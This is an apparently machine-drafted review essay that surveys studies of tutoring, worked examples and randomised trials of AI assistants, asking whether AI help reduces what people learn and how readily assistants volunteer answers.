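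Whether the student had reached an impasse seemed to matter more than what the tutor said, but learning also varied with the kind of explanation. Students more often learned a principle about objects that are slowing down when the tutor stated the general rule. Eight students had tutors who mathematically derived an equation for distance travelled. None of them learned it, compared with half of the other 14 students. Among students who had written a wrong version of that equation, four of six learned the right one when the tutor explained what was wrong with theirs, compared with one of seven when the tutor only corrected it. These numbers are tiny, and the last difference could easily be due to chance, but they suggest that an assistant may teach more by addressing a flaw in the user's reasoning than by justifying the right answer.

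The study is correlational, so it can't show that getting stuck caused the learning. The tutors chose when to step in, and they may have done so on steps that were harder to learn. Students also learned nothing in nearly half of the cases where they got stuck. VanLehn and colleagues suggest that tutors should let a student get stuck, prompt the student to find the right step and explain it, and explain it themselves only if that fails.

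### Conversation compared with reading

*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) describes seven experiments on whether students learn less when a short lesson replaces the conversation in step 4. The researchers tried to keep the content the same, whereas tutors in earlier comparisons had often covered points that the reading left out. An assistant makes a similar replacement when it responds to half-formed reasoning with a completed argument.

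Students first typed an answer to a question such as which vehicle experiences the greater force when a light car and a heavy truck collide head-on. (The forces are equal, but the car's motion changes more.) Some students then discussed their answer with a human tutor or with one of two computer tutors that could hold a simple conversation. Others read short lessons on the same principles and common errors and revised their answer. Everyone then studied a model answer. The lessons were the same for every student, whereas an AI assistant would respond to what the student had written.

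| Students | Reading material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Had studied college physics | Lessons written for such students | No reliable difference (two experiments) |
| Had studied college physics | A textbook, with no questions to answer | The computer tutor's students learned more |
| Had not studied college physics | Lessons written for students who had | Human tutors' students learned more in one experiment, and in another only if they had started with low scores |
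| Had not studied college physics | Lessons rewritten for beginners | Almost no difference (two experiments) |

In the first experiment, all the groups scored nearly the same. After the researchers adjusted for what students already knew, average scores ranged from 76% to 79%, and the students who read the lessons had the highest. They also finished in about an hour, while students with tutors took two to three hours. VanLehn and colleagues then ran another experiment to see whether conversation produced deeper learning that their tests had missed. This one included a test a week later and some less familiar problems, and they again found no reliable difference.

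The result changed when students who had never taken college physics used the same material. Those who spoke with a tutor scored 74%, those who typed to a tutor scored 66%, and those who read the lessons scored 57%. The gap between speaking and reading was 1.64 standard deviations, which is very large for an educational experiment. With a shorter set of problems, human tutors helped only students with low starting scores, who reached 62% with a tutor and 46% with the lessons. When the researchers rewrote the material for beginners and taught them the basics first, the advantage disappeared.

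VanLehn and colleagues explain this pattern by saying that conversation helped students who could not follow the lessons alone and added little for those who could. A tutor might have helped by supplying missing background, keeping the student's attention, or drawing out an answer and correcting it, but the experiments don't show which.

This means the advice that beginners should study worked examples applies only when they can follow the example. A completed argument written for experts may help a beginner very little, even if every step is right. The beginner might do better with a conversation in which the assistant finds out where they are lost.

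In the course rewritten for beginners, students who wrote and revised answers did no better on the multiple-choice test than students who only read the questions, lessons and model answers. The writers scored 49% and the readers 53%, which was not a reliable difference. Earlier trials had mostly suggested that producing answers helps. In VanLehn and colleagues' review of those trials, tutoring usually beat reading or listening alone, but usually tied when the comparison group also had to answer questions or solve problems. The beginners who only read may have done well because they had all already practised writing answers while learning the basics.

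### What students do with the help they get

People who receive an explanation can still explain it to themselves. In *Does learning from examples improved tutored problem solving?*, Renkl, Aleven and Salden describe an experiment by Robert Hausmann and Kurt VanLehn in which physics students studied solved problems line by line. Half of the students saw a justification with each line, and half saw only the line. Within each half, some students had to explain each line and others had to paraphrase it.

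Preliminary results suggest that a good explanation is not enough by itself. Students who paraphrased fully explained examples made more errors and asked for more help on the practice problems than students who did their own explaining. Results on later homework, including homework on a new topic, also favored the students who explained. Among students who had seen the justifications, those who explained did slightly better than those who paraphrased on a similar problem in an exam a week later, but the difference was just short of statistically significant.

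The students were well prepared, so the result may not hold for beginners. Paraphrasing also tends to suppress the explaining that some people do without being asked, so the experiment may understate how useful reading is. Even so, it suggests that the shop owner could use an assistant's completed argument by explaining why each step follows. The owner might then notice that nothing in the argument rules out a cause outside the page.

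Computer tutors for school mathematics often provide a series of hints for each step of a problem, starting with a pointer to the relevant rule and ending with the answer. In 2000, Vincent Aleven and Ken Koedinger reported that students using a geometry tutor reached the final hint on more than four fifths of the steps where they asked for help. They often clicked too fast to have read the hints in between, a behavior researchers call hint abuse.

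Ryan Baker and colleagues found in 2004 that students who often exploited a mathematics tutoring program, by clicking through hints or guessing rapidly, learned about two thirds as much as other students. Students who were already struggling may have been more likely to do this, so this behavior may not explain the whole gap. Students can also learn after they are given the answer. In 2008 Benjamin Shih and colleagues found that students who spent longer thinking after the final hint tended to learn more, as if they were treating it as a worked example.

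Hint abuse is a problem for the idea that assistants should begin with a question or a hint. The software in these studies gave the answer after a few clicks, and students clicked through the hints to reach it. A shop owner who is losing money has at least as strong a reason to ask an assistant for the answer right away.

### Who gains from generating an explanation

As the theories predicted, whether generating an explanation works better than receiving one depends on how much a person already knows. The advantage of generating one is clearest when compared with passive reading.

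Capable people can receive an explanation without learning less, though. Physics students who attempted a problem and then read a clear lesson learned as much as students who talked the problem through, and they took less time. Together with Roelle and colleagues' experiments, this suggests that an assistant should explain only after the user has made an attempt.

People who cannot yet follow an explanation gain most from a tutor who responds to them. An AI assistant could in principle be that tutor, and it is far better at conversation than the computer tutors of 2007. But the students in these experiments, like those in the studies of worked examples, wanted to learn and were given correct material.

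## Randomised trials that take the assistant away

Users of AI assistants can get a finished answer just by asking for it, which students in the tutoring experiments mostly could not do. Several groups of researchers have tested how this affects unaided performance. Most randomly assigned people to work with or without an assistant, then took the assistant away and gave everyone the same test.

These trials assign the assistant at random, so the groups should start out about equally able, and any large gap in their later scores is probably due to the assistant. This design can show that people learned less from a task than they would have without help. It gives much weaker evidence of deskilling, because the people working alone get practice in the meantime.

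### Ten minutes of fractions

Grace Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people in the United States for the three online experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, 354 participants earned $2.60 for about 13 minutes of fraction problems, which began with sums like 3/5 + 1/4 and became harder. For the first 12 problems, about half of the participants had a sidebar assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem.

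The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections, and the third used reading comprehension. The table shows how people did on the three test problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, after working alone | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, after working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, repaired | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
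| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The people who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments, and each difference was statistically significant. They also skipped more problems, but in the second experiment that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

The two measures overlap, because a skipped problem counts as unsolved. But skipping explains only part of the gap in the first experiment. People who had used AI solved about 71% of the problems they attempted, compared with about 82% for the others.

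Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in the first experiment. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass this check by copying. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 41 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI. The 41 presumably included many of the weakest in their group, so some of the 16-point gap would probably have appeared even if the assistant had no effect.

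In the second experiment, everyone did three easy problems before the assistant appeared, and the researchers dropped people who got all three wrong. This time the exclusions removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the group working alone. The group working alone also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the three easy problems and disappeared before the test. With these changes, the gap shrank to 6 points, which is the better estimate for fractions. The gap was about the same among people who had solved all three easy problems. They scored 78% after using AI and 85% after working alone.

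Even 6 points may partly reflect memory. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared during practice. People who had worked it out by hand a few minutes earlier may have remembered the method, or even the answer (11/20), better than people who had copied it. That would be a real effect of doing the work, but a narrower one than a general loss of skill with fractions.

The reading experiment is the closest of the three to everyday reasoning. Each question gave two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether esports are sports, and asked how one text's author would respond to the other. People answered five questions with or without AI and then three alone. To check whether uneven exclusions had produced the result, Liu and colleagues removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group, and the gap was still 11 points. As with the fractions, the experiment tested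 help that gives answers, because the assistant had the texts, the question and all four options and could name the right one.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the people who had been given AI how they had used it. Most (61%) said they had mainly got answers from it, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% said they had not used it. Those who mainly got answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the results of people who never had an assistant, who solved 77% and skipped 7%.

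People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the difference in scores doesn't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. The 12% who ignored the assistant solved 89% of the test problems, 12 points more than the comparison group, which also worked without help. This is probably because people who turn down an easy answer are more able or more determined than average. If so, people who asked for answers may have been less able or less determined than average, which would explain part of their low score.

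The groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, which is some evidence against this. People who got answers also scored 10 points lower on the test than on those easy problems, while people who asked for hints scored 5 points higher. But three one-step sums measure ability only crudely, and they don't measure how someone reacts to a three-step problem.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people who had used AI gave up more often. First, an assistant that finishes a problem in seconds may change people's sense of how long a problem should take. Working by hand would then feel like more effort, and each use of AI would make the next more tempting. Second, people who never struggle through a problem may not find out what they can do, and so give up on problems they could have solved. The experiments did not test either idea. The second also seems to require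 adults to become unsure whether they can do fractions after ten minutes, which seems a short time.

A more mundane explanation is that participants may have skipped problems because the instructions said that pay did not depend on correct answers. After watching an assistant do 12 problems, they may have seen little point in doing three more by hand for the same money. That judgement about whether the task was worth the effort might not carry over to a problem they care about, such as why their shop is losing sales.

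### A school where the marks counted

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, in lessons that counted towards their grades. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, then the students practised and took a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

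The school assigns students to ordinary classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of three kinds of help during practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had laptops with GPT Base, a chat window like ChatGPT that used OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions to help with the problem and do as the student asked. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solution, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but never the full solution.

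Students with only notes and a textbook earned 28% of the marks in practice and 32% in the exam. GPT Base raised practice marks by 14 percentage points, and GPT Tutor raised them by 36. In the exam, compared with the textbook group, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 5 points lower and those who had practised with GPT Tutor scored about the same. The abstract reports the GPT Base results as a 48% improvement in practice and a 17% reduction in the exam, which are percentages of the textbook group's rather low marks.

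For these students, the exam score is a much better measure than the practice score of whether the help was worthwhile, because practice problems matter mainly as preparation for later ones. If all tasks mattered equally, the earlier toy calculation would make GPT Base worthwhile for anyone who works unaided on fewer than 72% of tasks, given a gain of 13.7 points with help and a loss of 5.4 without it.

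Bastani and colleagues conclude that students copied GPT Base's answers without working through them. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. If students had learned its mistakes, they could have done worse on the exam, but its reasoning errors on a practice problem had no detectable effect on how they did on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice marks about as much as its reasoning errors, although students should have found arithmetic errors easier to catch. The chat logs also support the conclusion, since the message students sent most often was "What is the answer?"

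Assistants now solve school mathematics far more reliably than GPT-4 did in 2023. If the trial were repeated, students would probably get better marks in practice, and they would have even less reason to read the working.

GPT Tutor comes closer to elaboration, because it had to respond to the student's own attempt. Under its instructions, which appear in the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, it had to ask for the student's work before helping and explain why any mistaken step was wrong. It could also give the next step after those the student had worked out. Students using GPT Tutor sent more messages than those using GPT Base, and as the sessions went on, more of them tried to solve problems themselves.

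Even so, students who had practised with GPT Tutor did no better in the exam than students who had practised with a textbook. Allowing for chance, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. Almost none of the large improvement in practice marks therefore carried over to what students could do alone. The trial can't show that the hints prevented the harm, because GPT Tutor, unlike GPT Base, also had the correct solutions.

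Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

### Students who learned more with AI

Other trials have found that people learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, while the rest could use only ordinary sources. Everyone then took a short test alone. About a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, again alone. Correct answers earned tickets in a lottery with $100 prizes.

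On the first test, students without AI got 56% of the questions right, and students with access to it scored 6.7 points higher. A week later, the group without AI got 50%, and the group with access scored 5.1 points higher. The second essays from the group with access also scored about 0.4 points higher on ten-point scales for clarity and relevance to the question, although graders' overall ratings were not reliably higher. About a third of the students who could use ChatGPT never did, so the effect on those who used it was probably larger.

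Some of the immediate gain may be due to cheating, because students in the AI group broke the rules more often during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most about a third of that gain. The AI group was still ahead a week later, which cheating on the first test does not explain well.

How students spent their time suggests a better explanation. Those with AI spent less of the session writing and more of it reading and searching. The assistant took over some of the drafting, but the tests covered facts and concepts. In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, the assistant took over calculation, the skill being tested. People may learn less when an assistant does what they will later have to do alone, and more when it does something else and leaves them time for what they need to learn. If so, a reply that tidies the wording of the shop owner's explanation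 should do less damage than one that supplies the rival causes.

Trials with programmers fit this idea only partly. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with an assistant did substantially worse on a later test taken without it. But when Bassner and colleagues gave students in Munich unrestricted ChatGPT for a Java exercise, the students scored higher on the exercise and learned about as much as those without it. In two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, German students who practised Python with ChatGPT did somewhat better on later unaided tests, though neither difference was statistically significant. The assistant could have done much of the practice in all these cases, so how people use an assistant must matter as well as what it can do.

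Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to try to separate students by how they had used ChatGPT. About half of the ChatGPT users had mainly asked it to explain things, and about a third had asked it to write for them. Students who had it write for them handed in much better essays than students without AI, but their unaided essays a week later were not clearly better, at 0.19 standard deviations ahead. Students who had asked for explanations were 0.29 standard deviations ahead of the students without AI on that later test, but both figures are uncertain enough that the difference could be chance. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, students also chose how to use the assistant.

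Students with the lowest grades seemed to gain almost nothing from access to AI, while stronger students gained more. In the tutoring experiments, a written explanation also did little for students who lacked the background to follow it. An assistant can adapt its explanation to such a student, but the student first has to say what they don't understand.

### Better than a good class

Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard compared an AI tutor with active learning, in which students work on problems during class. Students in an introductory physics course learned more in less time with the tutor and reported more engagement and motivation, according to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* (2026). This was a demanding comparison because the course was already "very, very well taught", according to Kelly Miller, who worked on the trial and was quoted in Harvard Gazette's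 *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024).

The trial shows that an AI tutor can teach well, but not whether students would have learned more by reasoning alone, because both groups had help, either from the tutor or from teachers and classmates. The researchers also designed the tutor for the course and instructed it to take students through the material step by step, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots. They recommended using the tutor for students' first substantial encounter with difficult material, which would leave class time for more advanced problem-solving. Cognitive load theory predicts that explanations help most during that first encounter.

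Even help that includes full solutions can teach people something if the alternative is no help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those who received no help improved by 1.85%. People who received help written by human tutors improved about as much as the ChatGPT group. This fits the research on worked examples. Unlike the group without help here, Bastani and colleagues' comparison group had textbooks and notes from a lesson on the topic.

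Contractor and Reyes also combined their results with those of 13 other randomised trials, and found that AI raised unaided scores by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. This is evidence against the view that using AI generally makes students learn less. But several of the trials tested assistants that teachers supervised or researchers had specially designed, so the average doesn't describe what happens when people use a chatbot as they please. The average includes Bastani and colleagues' trial, but it covers only students, so it leaves out Liu and colleagues' trial of online volunteers and Shen and Tamkin's trial of software engineers. Including those two would presumably lower the average.

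The individual results vary a lot. Hou and colleagues had undergraduates review engineering material with an AI assistant or with lecture slides alone. Students given the assistant and a structured method for writing prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than the slides group, while those given the assistant without guidance scored 0.09 higher.

In a trial by Fischer and colleagues, students in Berlin studied two economics texts. Some had an AI tutor throughout, and others had the same tutor only after ten minutes of reading alone. The first group scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than students with no tutor. The second scored 0.13 higher, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the advice that people should try for themselves before getting help, because reading for ten minutes is not the same as attempting a problem and the difference between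 the two groups may be chance. Still, making people wait for help does not guarantee that they spend the time reasoning.

### The essay study with brain recordings

In a 2025 study, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had people write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) and found the weakest connectivity between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. Many people in that group also could not quote from an essay they had just written. In a later session, some of the ChatGPT group wrote without it, and their connectivity was still lower than that of people who had practised writing unaided.

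Only 54 people took part, and 18 of them returned for the session in which people switched conditions. The education researchers Vitomir Kovanović and Rebecca Marrone objected that the unaided writers had had three sessions to get used to the task, while the ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time. Familiarity with the task could therefore explain the difference. Other critics questioned the EEG analysis.

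Unlike fraction problems, the study's task at least involves building an argument, and people could use ChatGPT for ideas and wording as well as whole passages. But lower connectivity at most suggests that people think less, or differently, during the task, not that they learn less from it.

### What a sudden test leaves open

Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of taking the assistant away, so the effects they found may not last. Contractor and Reyes found effects that lasted a week, but those were gains. A delay can also reveal effects that an immediate test misses. Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught 69 children and teenagers to program, some with an AI code generator. The two groups did about equally well on an unaided test right after training. A week later, the group that had used AI did 0.41 standard deviations better on one task, though the evidence for a real difference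 was marginal. Psychologists who study desirable difficulties would have expected a delay to favor the group that had struggled more.

Surprise or irritation at losing the assistant might also lower scores. Liu and colleagues had said that the assistant would be missing for some problems, but not which ones. In the second and third experiments, the comparison group also lost a sidebar, but it contained tips, and losing those is less of a shock than losing a source of answers. A test the next day, when nobody expects to have the assistant, would help show whether lower scores come from a brief reaction or a lack of practice.

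Surprise is a less convincing explanation for the Turkish results, because every session ended with an exam and students could expect it after the first. Low stakes don't explain them either, since the marks counted. So the lower scores in that trial are better evidence of lost learning than the fraction results are. All the evidence on giving up, however, comes from people who had nothing to gain by continuing.

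Both trials also limited how people could use any time the assistant saved. Liu and colleagues gave both groups the same number of problems, so people with the assistant could not use the extra time to practise more. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same amount of time, and students had little else to do during it. They warn that students doing ordinary coursework may use AI to finish sooner, which could cancel the benefit.

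There is some evidence that students do finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to hand over. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to do word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Their odds of answering word problems correctly on supervised tests fell by 25%, also relative to graph problems. The researchers did not assign AI use at random and could not see who had used it, but the pattern is consistent with students spending the time they saved on something other than mathematics.

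These trials mostly tested assistants that supplied answers, explanations or drafts on request, which is their largest gap as evidence about assistants that elaborate users' reasoning. GPT Tutor built on students' work, but it guided them towards a solution the teachers already had. The shop owner's assistant, by contrast, extends a conclusion that may be false, and nobody has checked the answer it leads to.

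Some of the Middlebury students probably did bring ChatGPT an argument of their own. One student, writing about the obstacles to carbon capture, typed "i think that policy challenges is most difficult" and gave the political situation as the reason. This is half-formed reasoning, like the shop owner's message. Contractor and Reyes classified messages as requests to explain, summarise, draft, proofread or edit, or as "other", where they put this message and a question about keyboard shortcuts.

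To measure the effect of elaboration, a trial would have to ask everyone to begin an explanation, then have an assistant complete it for a randomly chosen half while the rest finished it themselves. A week later, everyone would work alone to explain a new case, such as the shop's rising returns, and the researchers would count the possible causes each person thought to check.

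## Records of what users ask for and what assistants volunteer

How much of a person's thinking an assistant displaces depends partly on what the person asks for and partly on what the assistant adds unprompted. The randomised trials mostly measured both together. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who asked for answers later did worse than people who asked for hints, but participants had chosen what to ask for. Screen recordings and chat logs show in more detail what people request, and researchers have also tested how readily assistants offer help unasked. Most of this evidence concerns help with set problems that have a known answer. Some of the logs also contain people's own attempts, so they more closely resemble cases where an assistant elaborates a user's reasoning.

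### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks: writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and writing a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. The programmers earned a flat $150 and knew that a quiz would follow, but the researchers told them to work as fast as they could.

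Screen recordings let the researchers check that people followed the rules. In an early pilot without recordings, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with a stricter warning, about 25% still did.

Programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, which everyone took without AI, and the others averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the difference is large (0.74 standard deviations). The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could easily be chance, although four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task and everyone with it finished.

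The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks, typically three compared with one. To fix some of those errors, they had to learn an idea that was on the quiz. For example, Trio reports an error if a programmer calls a function before passing it to Trio, and fixing this requires some understanding of how Trio runs functions. VanLehn and colleagues' physics students also learned mostly after getting stuck. But Shen and Tamkin did not plan the breakdown by question type in advance or vary how many errors people met, so this explanation is still a guess.

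Unlike the Turkish students who had practised with GPT Base, the programmers who used AI seem to have had some idea of what they had missed. They rated their learning lower than those who worked without it, and some wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or that they wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and sorted 24 of them into six patterns.

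| What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had the assistant write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the assistant check or fix the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
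| Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The two people with the best scores received the code first and tried to understand it afterwards. This fits better with research on worked examples and self-explanation, in which people learn from a finished solution by working out why it is right, than with the rule that learners should always produce the work themselves. Under that rule, the people who asked only about concepts should have scored best, because they did the most for themselves.

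Retyping the assistant's code did not have the same benefit. The nine people who retyped it scored about the same on the quiz as the nine who pasted it. Retyping took longer, but people can retype code without thinking about what it does.

The lowest scores came from people who kept asking the assistant to check or repair the code. If the code was their own, this pattern is the closest to elaboration, because the assistant was working on something they had begun. Perhaps they scored badly because the assistant diagnosed errors for them, and the quiz tested that skill. But struggling people also tend to ask for more help, so a weak grasp of Trio could explain both the low scores and the long times.

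The groups are far too small to settle this. Only two people used the most successful pattern, and if a third had used it and scored 39%, the group's average would have fallen from 86% to 70%. Shen and Tamkin also defined the patterns after the experiment, and 24 people can be divided into groups in many ways.

Participants also chose how to use the assistant, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so those who asked how Trio works may have been more curious or more experienced than those who asked for the code. A bigger sample would not fix this problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* raises it too, and Anthropic draws no causal link between the patterns and the scores.

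The 12 people in the three better groups averaged 69%, weighted by group size, about the same as the 67% averaged by the programmers who had no assistant. This doesn't show that asking for explanations protects people, because those 12 were roughly the top half of the group with AI. A fairer comparison would be with the top half of the group without it, who must have averaged more than 67%. So even the more thoughtful users may have learned less than they would have alone.

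### What people ask for in ordinary use

Chat logs cover many more people than the recordings, and the people in them have real deadlines. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, used a language model to classify 500 conversations between university students and AI assistants. Students mainly sought answers in 92% of conversations with an unrestricted assistant and 66.5% of conversations with tools that teachers had designed to guide them. They mainly explored ideas in 2% and 15.5%, respectively. The tools belonged to different courses, so the difference may not be due to the tools alone.

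Some students also resisted guidance. One biochemistry course used two chatbots in turn. The first would answer when pressed, while the second was supposed to reply only with questions until students showed they understood. On a scale from 0 to 1, students' resistance averaged 0.16 with the first and 0.33 with the second. The stricter chatbot came later in the semester, though, when students were closer to their exams and may have had less patience.

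These labels can be misleading. Under Kobler and colleagues' measure, a student who asks for practice questions does not count as exploring, even though testing oneself is one of the best-supported ways to learn. Two people who labelled the same 100 conversations agreed on the exact category only 59% of the time.

Younger students look more conscientious in *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026), which covers 98 adolescents. On average, 75% of a student's requests were for help in carrying on with the work and 25% were for an answer, though the researchers had not finished checking these figures against human judgement. Before starting, only 11.8% of students had said they wanted just the final solutions. But *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026) found only a loose connection between what students said they wanted from an AI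 tutor and what they then asked it for. They asked for answers somewhat more often than they had expected to.

An earlier analysis of 574,740 student chats with Anthropic's assistant Claude falls in between. According to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*, Anthropic sorted the chats by whether students wanted a problem solved or something produced, and by whether they asked for it directly or worked on it with Claude. Each of the four combinations made up 23% to 29% of the chats, so students made direct requests in about half of them.

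There is less evidence about people who are not students. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, all with more than one exchange. People built on earlier replies in 85.7% of the conversations. Only 30% included instructions about how Claude should interact with the user, such as a request to push back on the user's assumptions. In the rest, Claude's default behavior largely determined how much of the reasoning it supplied.

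People also questioned Claude slightly less when it produced something that looked finished, such as a document or a program. They were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to ask for its reasons. Anthropic notes that they may have checked the work elsewhere, for instance by running the program.

### A test of when assistants interrupt

To find out how readily assistants step in, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, built a test called INT-BENCH. It has four steps:

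1. A small language model, playing a student, tries to solve a problem alone and writes out its reasoning.
2. A more capable model, playing a teacher, has the correct solution and sees the first 50 characters of the student's reasoning, which is less than a line of text.
3. The teacher either waits, in which case it sees another 50 characters, or sends the student a message. It can send only one.
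4. If the teacher sends a message, the student goes back to that point in its reasoning, reads the message, and continues from there to a new answer.

The researchers ran four teacher models on 1,500 problems, split equally among mathematics, finding errors in code, and brain teasers. The teachers interrupted in 90% of cases, after an average of 18% of the student's reasoning. They often interrupted on problems that the student had solved alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so on 98% of these problems and its GPT-OSS-120B on 100%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash interrupted less often, at least in mathematics, where it did so on 37% of all problems and on 13% of those the student had solved.

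The teachers had some reason to step in early, since nobody can tell from 50 characters whether a student will succeed, and this student got 57% of the problems wrong. But a teacher lost nothing by waiting, because it could read more and still step in later. Teo and colleagues also tried showing the teachers all of the student's reasoning and telling them whether the answer was right. The teachers then stepped in on 54% of problems, and on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved. So these models can hold back when they're told that a student doesn't need help, but an assistant in an ordinary conversation rarely has that information.

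On the code problems, the researchers told GPT-5.2 to step in only if truly necessary, or to help the student reason independently, but it still interrupted every time, at about the same point. When the instalments were 300 characters long, it also interrupted after the first one. GPT-5.2 seems to have helped as soon as it could, so the 18% figure partly reflects how often the test gave the models a chance to help.

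One of the brain teasers shows the word BEETROOT turning into YOURSELF a letter at a time, and the solver has to work out what advice this gives. The answer is "be true to yourself", which is roughly how "beetroot to yourself" sounds. GPT-5.2 interrupted before the student had finished its first sentence and explained that BEETROOT sounds like "be true to" and that YOURSELF stays the same. A human teacher with the same puzzle read four steps of the student's reasoning and then suggested saying the phrase out loud.

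The researchers recruited this person and 49 others to teach the same student model on 30 of the brain teasers. Half of the 50 had to decide as they read, as the models did.

| On the same 30 brain teasers | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted | 74% | 94% |
| Share of the reasoning they read first | 74% | 24% |
| Interrupted when the student would have succeeded | 37% | 72% |
| Messages that revealed the full solution | 5% | 14% |
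| Messages that nearly gave the solution away | 30% | 45% |

People sometimes told the student only that it was on the wrong track or doing well, which the models never did. However, people may have said less for reasons unrelated to teaching. They were paid $12 an hour and had to stop to type each message, whereas a model can write one without effort. About half of them had never taught, so the models are being compared with ordinary people rather than skilled tutors.

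The interruptions did improve the student's answers. About 25% of them turned a wrong answer into a right one, and about 5% turned a right answer into a wrong one. On the code problems, the student did better when it had to answer immediately after reading the message than when it kept reasoning. Teo and colleagues suggest that many of the messages contained so much of the solution that the student only had to copy it.

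They then gave the student 300 new problems that needed the same skills, along with a record of an earlier problem and the teacher's help on it. With this record, the student's accuracy was 2 percentage points lower in mathematics, 4 points lower on code and 4 points higher on brain teasers than with no record. None of these differences was reliable. A record of the student's own unaided attempt had about as little effect.

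This test used language models as the students, so it shows how assistants behave but not what people learn. Reading a record of earlier help gives a model more text to work from but does not change its underlying abilities. A person might learn a method from the same message or lose interest after an interruption, and the test could not detect either.

A chat assistant also differs from the teachers in INT-BENCH because it normally replies every time a user writes, so the practical question is how much it puts in the reply. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as mathematics tutors. Some simulated students wanted a hint before trying the next step themselves, and others wanted a demonstration. The tutors respected these wishes fairly well, averaging 75 out of 100 with students who wanted hints and 87 with students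 who wanted demonstrations. All 20 scored higher with the students who wanted demonstrations.

Even models from the same company can differ widely. In Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues' *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a simulated statistics student asked for help understanding why a measure of fit kept falling as they added variables to a model, but asked the assistant not to explain it directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested adding random variables to a small dataset and watching what happened, while Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, gave the explanation.

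### What real students received

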